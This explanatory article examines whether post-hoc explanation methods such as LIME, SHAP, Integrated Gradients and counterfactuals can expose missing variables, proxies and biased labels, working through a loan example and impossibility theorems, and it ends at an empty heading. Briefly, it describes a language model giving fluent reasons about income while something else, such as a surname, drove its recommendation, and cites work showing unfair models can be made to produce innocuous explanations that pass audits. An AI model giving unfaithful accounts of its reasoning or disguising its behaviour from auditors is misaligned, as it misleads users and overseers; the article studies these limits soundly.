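# Whether post-hoc explanations can reveal what an AI model left out or learned from biased data

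## What post-hoc explanations report, and what can be missing from them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output produced after training, either by a separate method or by the model itself when asked for its reasons. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, and a post-hoc explanation is short enough to read. Many people also hope these explanations will reveal faults, such as a relevant fact the model never received, a feature it should not be using, or incorrect training data. Whether explanations can do that depends on the fault and on the information available to the explanation method.

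*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Suppose the bank also cites a debt-collection account on the applicant's credit record. Both reasons may be true of the model. But the applicant may have £60,000 in savings that the form had no box for, and the collection account may belong to a stranger with the same name. Nobody could learn either fact from the two reasons alone.

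US lenders have long had to give reasons of this kind when they refuse credit. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), a refusal notice must give the actual principal reasons, in practice no more than four. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" when the applicant's residence was too short. Four reasons are few compared with the number of features a credit model can use. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on a set of US credit models, one of which used 1,306 features.

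### How the methods work

The best-known methods are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and treats the model as a sealed box. To explain one refusal, the program makes thousands of altered copies of the application by switching some of its features off, runs every copy through the model and records the outputs. Copies close to the original get more weight. The program then fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

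$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the application $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The penalty keeps the list short, so a feature with a modest effect can drop out. Ribeiro and colleagues also described a limitation that adjusting the penalty would not fix. If an image model labels sepia photographs "retro", LIME cannot explain this by the presence or absence of patches of the picture, because the tint is not in any particular patch.

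Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. One starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of the move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $M$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

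$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

where $R$ runs over every possible order, $S^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$.

In an invented example, the bank's model predicts a 10% chance of default on average. Income alone raises that to 18%, the collection account alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 36%. Income adds 8 points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its score is the mean, 12. The collection account adds 10 or 18, so its score is 14. The average prediction of 10% plus the two scores equals 36%.

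Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values satisfy this exact sum together with two other properties. The exact sum can make the list of scores look more complete than it is. The scores fully account for the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant, but they don't account for any error in that output.

The proof also leaves open the choice of $v$, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls "itself consequential". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two main options. Interventional SHAP breaks the statistical ties between the known features and the rest, so a feature that the model does not use scores zero. Observational SHAP keeps the ties, so such a feature can get a nonzero score merely because it correlates with others. Chen and colleagues trained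 a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, and it scored zero under interventional SHAP but not under observational SHAP.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" favors interventional SHAP for explaining a loan refusal and tests it on records from the lending site LendingClub. In the test, each applicant's top-ranked features were set to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional SHAP.

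Gradient maps suit neural networks. The program computes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel or word, which measures how much the output would change if that input changed slightly, and displays large values as bright spots. When a prediction is very confident, the derivative is close to zero, which makes the map hard to read. A bright spot also does not show what the network does with that part of the picture. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

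Because people seldom think in pixels or database columns, a concept-based explanation measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "financially stretched". The user supplies examples that do and don't fit the concept. The program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two groups, then measures how the output responds to a shift in that direction. It does not measure the effect of concepts that nobody thought to name.

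Training-data attribution ranks past examples instead of features. The ideal procedure would delete one old loan from the training data, retrain the model, measure how much the applicant's score changes, and repeat this for every old loan. That takes far too much computation for a large model, so most methods estimate the change from the model's gradients. They produce a list of influential past borrowers, but someone still has to check whether those borrowers' records were right.

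A counterfactual explanation, like the £45,000 figure, gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Usually a program searches for the smallest such change. This requires a common scale for comparing, for example, £15,000 more in income with six more months in a job, and Barocas and colleagues stress that the data do not supply one. The lender's choice of scale therefore helps determine which reason the applicant receives. For refusal notices, the official American guidance suggests instead finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants. This method identifies the applicant's largest shortfalls, which a counterfactual can omit. Someone who hears only about the £45,000 may never learn how heavily the collection account weighed.

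A user can ask a language model to explain its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text reasons for an answer from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before answering. The model generates both in the same way as it generates the answer, and ordinary text generation does not check the reasons against the computation behind the answer. A loan officer who asks a chatbot why it recommended refusing a loan could get a fluent paragraph about income even if something else drove the recommendation.

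### Three kinds of omission

The savings are a missing variable, meaning they are relevant to the outcome but were never among the model's inputs. LIME cannot switch off a feature that the application does not contain, and a counterfactual search cannot vary it. Observational SHAP could give savings a score, as it did for body mass index, but only if someone had recorded them. To find the gap, someone has to compare the model's inputs with what lending experts consider relevant, then collect the savings data and test whether adding it helps a model predict default.

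Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. Rudin argues that a judge could see the gap directly if the model were transparent. That is right, but judges would notice the gap because they already know that seriousness matters.

An unused variable is an input that the model ignored. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an experiment that included a constructed example. The model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, and it wrongly refused someone with an income of £280,000 because that applicant's path through the tree never reached a split on income. Finding such an omission means comparing the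 data the lender held with the features that affected the output. One explanation format in the experiment listed all the available data, while another showed only the features that the algorithm considered. A person reading the shorter list has to notice unaided that income is missing. Ignoring a variable may also be sensible, and only a comparison of predictions with actual repayments can show whether it was a mistake.

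An unreported factor changes the model's output but does not appear in the explanation. For example, if the number of recent credit applications also raised our applicant's risk but ranked fifth, a notice that lists four reasons would omit it. Similarly, a language model that reads the file might change its recommendation because of the applicant's surname but give only reasons about income. We can test for an unreported factor by running the model on two applications that differ only in that factor, comparing the outputs, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. This requires access to the model and a suspicion about what to vary, but no new facts about the applicant, so an unreported factor is much easier to establish than a missing variable.

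### Four kinds of bias or error

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Suppose the bank used a certain version of its paper form during a recession, when many borrowers defaulted. The form's version number then predicts default in the old records but has no bearing on whether a new applicant can repay. If an explanation lists the version number among the reasons for a refusal, anybody at the bank can see that it shouldn't matter. To confirm the problem, the bank would compare the model's accuracy on the old records with its accuracy on loans for which form version and default are unrelated. Feature attributions are well suited to finding this fault because the spurious feature is an input, it affects the output, and people can tell from its name that it is irrelevant.

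A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one, as a postcode can indicate race. If an explanation lists "postcode" as a reason, that does not show whether the model is using it as a stand-in for race or for something legitimate, such as local house prices. Finding out requires comparing postcodes with applicants' race, which the lender may not have on file, and then comparing the model's decisions for applicants of different races who repay equally well.

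Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give weight to an attribute that the model does not take as an input. Chen and colleagues suggest using observational SHAP to detect when a model depends implicitly on an excluded attribute, such as race, because it can still give that attribute a score. Rudin regards such an explanation as false. An explanation model might attribute a person's predicted arrest to race and match the original model's predictions well, even though the original uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. On this view, the news organisation ProPublica went wrong when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Rudin is right about what the model computes, but anyone asking whom its decisions affect needs to know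 about a correlation with race.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded training label and the quantity it is meant to measure. For example, the bank might have recorded a "default" whenever it passed an account to debt collectors, and its staff might have done so sooner for customers in poorer districts. A model trained on those records would learn to predict the staff's behaviour as well as the borrowers'. Its explanations would list income, district and past arrears, which all sound like causes of default. The bias would show up in a comparison of the recorded labels with an independent measure of who actually stopped paying, but a feature attribution includes neither. Training-data attribution at least identifies particular old loans whose labels somebody could check.

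Last comes the wrong entry in one person's record: the stranger's collection account. The applicant has to compare the value that the model received with the facts, and the applicant is the person best placed to do it. Belton and colleagues included an error of this type, a collection account that the hypothetical applicant had never had, and it was the only error in their experiment that participants could check directly. American refusal notices serve this purpose among others. They belong, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* puts it, to a wider framework for recourse against decisions that rest on inaccurate data. The mechanism depends on the faulty entry making the list. A bank that sends only the £45,000 counterfactual gives the applicant a reason to look for a better-paid job, and no reason to look at the credit file. (Wrong entries also trouble criminal-risk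 scores, where Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail.)

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately represents what the model does, is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which the explanation seems reasonable to a person. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, which adds that faithfulness has nothing to do with giving the correct argument for solving the task.

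An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a component trained on sample explanations to write textual explanations of a model's decisions. It learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on it.

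The opposite combination matters just as much for finding omissions. Suppose two people apply to the bank with the same income and the same collection account, but one has £60,000 in savings and the other has nothing. The model receives identical inputs for both, so it gives each a 36% risk of default, and SHAP gives each 12 points for income and 14 for the account. These scores describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but the model may be badly wrong about the saver. A better explanation method would not help, because the explanation contains no mistake to correct. An explanation that cited the lack of savings data as a reason for the 36% would seem more sensible to a banker, but it would be less faithful to the model.

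Wachter and colleagues treat a counterfactual as a statement about what a decision-maker believes, and they acknowledge that such beliefs need not reflect reality. In their example, a man considers a woman trustworthy because she is a Capricorn, so "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" is a good explanation of his trust.

Regulators have focused on faithfulness. According to Blattner and Spiess, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of the methods behind their refusal notices, especially when those methods approximate a complex model, but did not specify how. Researchers have proposed formal measures of faithfulness that might serve this purpose. A lender could satisfy all of them even if its application form never asked about savings, because they only test whether an explanation matches the model.

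### The wolf in the snow, and the case against explaining black boxes

Much of the hope that explanations would uncover bad data comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

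They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might use. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the patches that had counted towards each prediction. After seeing them, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

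The result is striking but narrow. The researchers knew the fault in advance, and it was a spurious feature that anyone can recognise in a photograph. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow before they saw the explanations. The same students answered both times, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because nobody saw explanations of a reliable classifier.

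The paper's text example is less famous but arguably more telling, because nobody had planted the misleading words in the data. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The same kind of classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects that the researchers gathered separately. Removing many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on the held-out posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have favoured the model that did worse on the web pages.

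Rudin made the best-known case against post-hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. She would call most explanations "summaries of predictions". For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can read directly, and she disputes that these have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

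This argument is strongest against LIME-style explanations, which are substitute models. It is weaker against a counterfactual, because the bank can verify the £45,000 claim by running its model once more, and the verified claim is true however much it leaves out. A readable model would fix only some of the problems in the loan case. It would leave no factors unreported and make unused variables easy to spot, but the savings would still be missing, and the biased default labels would still look like ordinary defaults.

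Readable models do give someone who knows the data a better chance of noticing problems. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. In the process, the team corrected problems in the dataset and found false assumptions about how the data arose.

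Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, grants many of the criticisms but argues that science often advances through simplifications. An imperfect explanation can still yield a testable hypothesis, and the conclusion then rests more on the test than on the explanation. In the newsgroup example, LIME pointed to the header words, and testing the classifier on separate web pages showed how poorly it generalised.

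Oh limits the defence to scientific work with models that researchers can freely examine, and a refused applicant has neither the access nor the means to run a follow-up study. The defence also assumes that the model approximates the real phenomenon well. A missing variable or a biased label puts that assumption in doubt, so an investigator who suspects either has to check the model against the real phenomenon before using its explanations to draw conclusions about that phenomenon.

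## What can be proved about feature attributions

Suppose SHAP gives an applicant's existing debt a score of zero. The bank might conclude that debt makes no difference for this applicant, and that paying some of it off would not help. That conclusion can be badly wrong even when the SHAP scores are calculated correctly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a wide range of models, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near a given input.

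### Completeness and linearity

The theorems cover feature attributions that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if an input's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output at a baseline, which is either a reference input or an average over many inputs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j(f,x)$ is the score of feature $j$ when model $f$ receives input $x$, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mu$ is the distribution the baseline inputs are drawn from. This is the same sum as in the earlier loan example, where the average prediction of 10% plus the two scores came to 36%.

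A method is linear if combining models combines their scores in the same way:

$$\phi_j(af+bg,\,x) = a\,\phi_j(f,x) + b\,\phi_j(g,x)$$

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. A gradient map uses the slope at the input alone. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input, then multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

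$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The problem with these two properties, desirable as they sound, is easiest to see in a model that adds up a separate function $g_j$ for each feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for such a model, SHAP gives feature $j$ the value of $g_j$ for this applicant minus the average value of $g_j$. This score does not depend on the slope of $g_j$ at the applicant's own value, which someone deciding whether to pay off a debt needs to know.

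### A zero score for a feature that matters

Let $t$ be the applicant's existing debt in units of £10,000, and suppose the bank's model adds $f(t) = 2t - t^2$ to the applicant's credit score. A little debt helps, because it comes with a repayment record, and a lot of debt hurts. The applicant owes £20,000, so $t = 2$, and the baseline is no debt at all. The attribution is

$$f(2) - f(0) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

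Integrated Gradients also gives debt an attribution of zero, because the changes in the score along the path cancel. The slope, $2 - 2t$, is positive up to £10,000 of debt and negative beyond it, so the score rises by one point and then falls by one point. But at $t = 2$ the slope is $-2$. Repaying £1,000 would raise the applicant's score by 0.19, and repaying £10,000 would raise it by a full point. A refusal notice that listed only features with large attributions would leave out the debt, which may be the only feature the applicant can change.

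A feature's attribution depends on the baseline. The same applicant's attribution is $-1$ when measured from £10,000 of debt and $+3$ when measured from £30,000. This also happens with real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an experiment in which Integrated Gradients gave most features scores with different signs depending on whether the baseline was zero or the mean. The paper argues that this is not a failure, since different baselines answer different questions. That is fair as long as the reader knows which question the score answers. None of these baselines answers the applicant's question about paying off £1,000.

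### From the example to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such questions as hypothesis tests. One example is whether the model depends on an applicant's debt within £1,000 of its current value. The two hypotheses are that the output stays flat over that range and that it changes by some stated amount. A test takes the attribution scores and returns yes or no, perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the model does depend on the feature, and its specificity is the probability of a no when the model does not. Both refer to the least favourable model of each kind, because a guarantee has to hold for whichever model the bank has.

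Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. Any other rate of guessing gives the same total. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models includes some that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Functions made of a few straight segments are enough, and neural networks can easily produce those. The second is that the baseline includes values outside the input's neighbourhood, so the model's behaviour there can offset its behaviour near the input.

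Comparing the loan model above with one that ignores debt shows most of the argument. This applicant's debt gets a score of zero in both models, so a test that uses only these scores to decide whether a model uses debt must answer yes with the same probability $p$ for both. It is then right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These sum to 1, as they would for random guessing.

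The test fails even when the score is large. Suppose a debt of £20,000 scores 3. One model's output might rise from 0 at no debt to 3 at £15,000 and stay flat from there. Another's might rise from 0 at no debt to 5 at £10,000 and then fall steadily, reaching 3 at £20,000. The scores are identical, but repaying £1,000 would change only the second model's output. The same reasoning applies to algorithmic recourse, the problem of working out how someone should change a feature to get a better result, because a rising line and a falling line can pass through the same point.

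Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the result to spurious features. Interventional SHAP gives an unused feature a score of zero, so a nonzero score for the version number of the bank's paper form, if SHAP computed it exactly, would prove that the model uses the version number somewhere and would be a good reason to investigate. But a score of zero for one applicant would not prove that the model ignores the version number.

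### Experiments, and asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether these failures also occur in ordinary trained models. For each attribution method, they plotted sensitivity against the rate of false alarms, a graph known as a ROC curve, on which random guessing follows the diagonal. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed close to the diagonal, which is evidence that the problem is not confined to models built to cause it.

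Their simple alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model repeatedly on inputs that would settle it. For the applicant with £20,000 of debt, a single extra run at £19,000 reveals the gain of 0.19. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is defined, repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

How many runs does this take? Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, analysed a closely related test. An auditor draws random pairs of inputs that are identical except for one feature, and looks for a pair on which the model's decisions differ. If the decisions differ on at least a share $\epsilon$ of all such pairs, then on the order of

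$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs will reveal the dependence with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the share is 1%, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. When it is 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. The test never raises a false alarm, because one differing pair is proof. But if the feature matters on fewer pairs than the chosen threshold, there is no guarantee of finding out.

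Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to check whether a model uses a feature. If the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, one counterfactual, the closest input that gets a different decision, is enough. The change from the applicant to the counterfactual is always in the direction of the model's weights, so a feature that does not change has a weight of zero. For decision trees, where the explanation is the path that an application follows through the tree, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the worst case. Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, which are rules describing a region where most or all inputs get the same decision. Anchors saved no queries in the worst case, but typical anchors saved many in their experiments.

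All these guarantees assume that the model's owner answers truthfully. Those that rely on explanations also require the auditor to know the type of model, which a lender's refusal notice does not include.

### Which models escape

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it may not hold for a narrower class. Linear models are the clearest exception. If the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, SHAP gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. Anyone who knows the average can divide the score by $x_j - \bar{x}_j$ to recover the weight, unless the applicant's value equals the average. This works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behavior far from the applicant cannot cancel its behavior nearby.

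Even then, recovering the weight does not show whether the model should use the feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods can give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. Suppose the bank's income column combines regular pay with one-off bonuses, and a separate column lists the bonuses. If only regular pay predicts repayment, a good linear model subtracts the bonus, so the bonus gets a weight and a score even though it does not predict repayment. The score is faithful to the model, but an analyst looking for spurious features could mistake the bonus for one, delete it and make the model worse.

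Plain gradients also avoid this problem when changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they are not complete, and they are exact for infinitesimal changes. In the debt example, the gradient is correctly $-2$. But gradients can fail for larger changes. An applicant who owes £10,000 is at the top of the curve, where the gradient is zero, yet owing £5,000 more or £5,000 less would lower the score by 0.25.

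Günther and colleagues worked out more generally what someone must already know for an explanation to help. They start with all the models a person considers possible and keep those that give the observed output for one applicant. Then they keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other applicants. Otherwise, the person learns nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

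| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is bounded and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Some input with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| The closest input with a different decision | (informative for all of these) | it really is the closest |

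The row for gradients is easy to check on the debt curve. Suppose the bank discloses that the slope at £20,000 is $-2$ and that the slope never changes by more than 2 for each £10,000 of debt. Borrowing another £5,000 must then lower the applicant's score by between 0.75 and 1.25 points. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the slope at £20,000 doesn't restrict what the score could be at £25,000.

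SHAP runs the model on many altered inputs, but its scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs to a finite set of other applicants, by isolating each one in a tiny region, without changing the scores. This holds even for models that add up one function per feature, where SHAP is supposed to work best. More explanations do not help, as long as their number is finite.

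The last row of the table matters for refusal notices. If £45,000 is the smallest income that would have secured the loan, and no smaller change of any kind would have done so, the applicant learns that any application closer to their own would also have been refused. Practical search programs do not guarantee that they have found the closest successful case, and without that guarantee the applicant learns only the decision for the same application with an income of £45,000.

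These results hold even when the provider is honest and the computation is perfect. Under their strict standard, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what someone could infer with high probability from many explanations, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. A bank that tests every suspicion against the model loses little if some are wrong, but an applicant who gets one explanation and has no access to the model is in a much worse position.

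### When a zero does mean something

Analysts often average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. The average would reveal the effect of the debt curve, because debt scores 1 for an applicant who owes £10,000, even though it scores 0 for the one who owes £20,000. This leaves open whether a feature that scores zero for everybody is safe to discard.

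A SHAP value of zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect on a model's output. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose data lie on a ring in two dimensions. One feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the output varies with it. This happens because SHAP mixes feature values from different records and so runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's real effect.

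The same paper offers a fix that provides one of the few positive guarantees in this literature. It considers every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that no real record contains. A feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this set if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in the set. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before computing the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's average SHAP value on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has only a small effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, even when it approximates the true values poorly.

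This does not contradict the finding that any finite number of SHAP explanations can be uninformative. The exact result requires a zero at every point of the extended set. The practical version is about small average effects, which leaves room for rare exceptions. It supports a statement about a feature's overall role in one trained model, but not about what would happen to a particular applicant. Retraining raises a separate difficulty. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously reflect each model, stay stable across retrained models and put every feature in order.

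### Can query access ever certify a fair procedure?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make a much broader claim in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calling post-hoc methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Procedural fairness, as they use the term, requires a model to apply the same reasoning to different groups as well as give them comparable results. A lender could approve men and women at equal rates and still penalize women more heavily for the same debt.

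Popoola and Sheppard start from a definition that requires the distribution of explanations not to depend on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task. They assume that the explanation method can use only the model's inputs and outputs, and that the auditor checks the model on different inputs from those it receives in deployment. A fair model and an unfair one can then give identical outputs on every input the auditor checks, so they receive identical explanations. Earlier research had shown that people can make unfair models yield innocuous explanations, and Popoola and Sheppard present their result as a generalisation of that finding.

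The proof works only because the auditor examines one set of inputs and the model is used on another. The definition makes fairness a property of the explanations themselves, so if two models received the same explanation for every person in the population, they would be equally fair, and the auditor would have no difference in fairness to detect.

That step doesn't depend on explanations either. If two models give the same outputs on every input the auditor tries, any calculation from those outputs gives the same result for both. Comparing approval rates would miss the difference between the models, and so would swapping surnames on otherwise identical applications. The claim is therefore better read as a limit on every black-box test that does not cover the inputs that matter. This limit also applies to repeated querying, the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and they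 acknowledge that query tests have limits of their own. However many values of debt the bank tries, a rich enough class of models contains another model that gives the same outputs at all of them and a different output somewhere in between.

Research on auditing without explanations has found similar limits. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive classes of models, no black-box strategy can do better than uniform random sampling. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) derives a minimum number of queries that an audit needs even when the model's owner is honest.

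"Never certify" is too strong for narrower questions. If the auditor draws test cases at random from the applications the bank actually receives, and the bank uses the same model throughout, the mismatch disappears and ordinary statistics apply. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) similarly tests whether a fixed model stays within a stated tolerance on a fixed pool of cases. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) computes a range for a fairness measure from queries to a language model, also on a fixed pool. Both show that query access can support a definite statement about outcomes for a specified set of people, although neither certifies the reasoning behind the decisions.

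Post-hoc inspection can give an auditor a lower bound on unfairness, because if it finds a violation, the model is at least that unfair. Popoola and Sheppard also say that it gives a lower bound on procedural fairness, but their own proposition seems to rule that out, since an unfair model can pass the inspection.

Popoola and Sheppard also make a causal argument, which holds up better. Real records show each person with only one race or sex, so they do not show what would have happened to the same person in another group. An auditor with query access can partly get round this by changing the recorded attribute and running the model again. But a different race might also have meant a different postcode, school or income, and the auditor cannot work out which of those to change without knowing how the attribute affects people's lives. Popoola and Sheppard prefer models that people can read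 directly, or models trained under a fairness constraint. A readable model would let the auditor examine its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, but the auditor would still need to know how the attribute affects things like postcode and school.

People outside the company have a harder task, because they may have to check the explanations as well as the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers users who pool their decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. With many features, these users can need impractically many queries. The more local an explanation is, the fewer other people's decisions it can be checked against.

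It is far easier to prove that a model has a fault than to prove that it has none. If two applications differ only in the surname and get different decisions, that proves the model responds to surnames. If many such pairs get the same decision, there could still be a rare exception, though random sampling can give an upper bound on how common such exceptions are.

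## Simulations in which the missing variable is known

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that produces the outcomes, hide one of its variables from the model, and compare the resulting explanation with the rule. This shows how far the missing variable distorted the explanation, which nobody can determine with real data because the values needed for the comparison don't exist.

### Where the missing variable's effect goes

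The simplest case needs only arithmetic. Let $x$ be an applicant's income and $z$ the applicant's savings, both measured as distances from the average. Suppose the applicant's true capacity to repay is $y = x + z$. Higher earners tend to save more, so among people with income $x$, savings average $0.5x$. The bank records income but not savings, and the best prediction it can make is

$$\hat{y} = x + 0.5x = 1.5x$$

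An applicant with $x = 2$ and $z = -1$ earns well and has saved little. The model predicts 3, but the true value is 1. SHAP attributes all 3 points to income. Because SHAP is complete and the average prediction is zero, the scores sum to exactly 3, with no gap to suggest that a variable is missing.

If the bank had recorded savings, the best model would be $x + z$, and SHAP would have given this applicant 2 points for income and $-1$ for savings. Leaving savings out raised the SHAP value for income from 2 to 3. The model's weight on income included the part of savings that income predicts, and the rest, $z - 0.5x$, became error. That error averages zero at every level of income, so plotting the errors against income would not reveal the omission either. The bank would notice that its predictions are often far off, but chance could produce the same errors.

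Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the true rule is $y = \beta x + \gamma z$ and $z$ averages $\delta x$, a model without $z$ gives $x$ a weight of $\beta + \gamma\delta$ instead of $\beta$. This weight is right for predicting $y$ from $x$, but it would mislead an applicant who wants advice on what to change. If the applicant's income rises by one unit while savings stay the same, their real capacity rises by 1 point, but the model's score rises by 1.5. If $\gamma\delta$ is negative and large enough, the weight on $x$ has the wrong sign.

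### The subscription simulation

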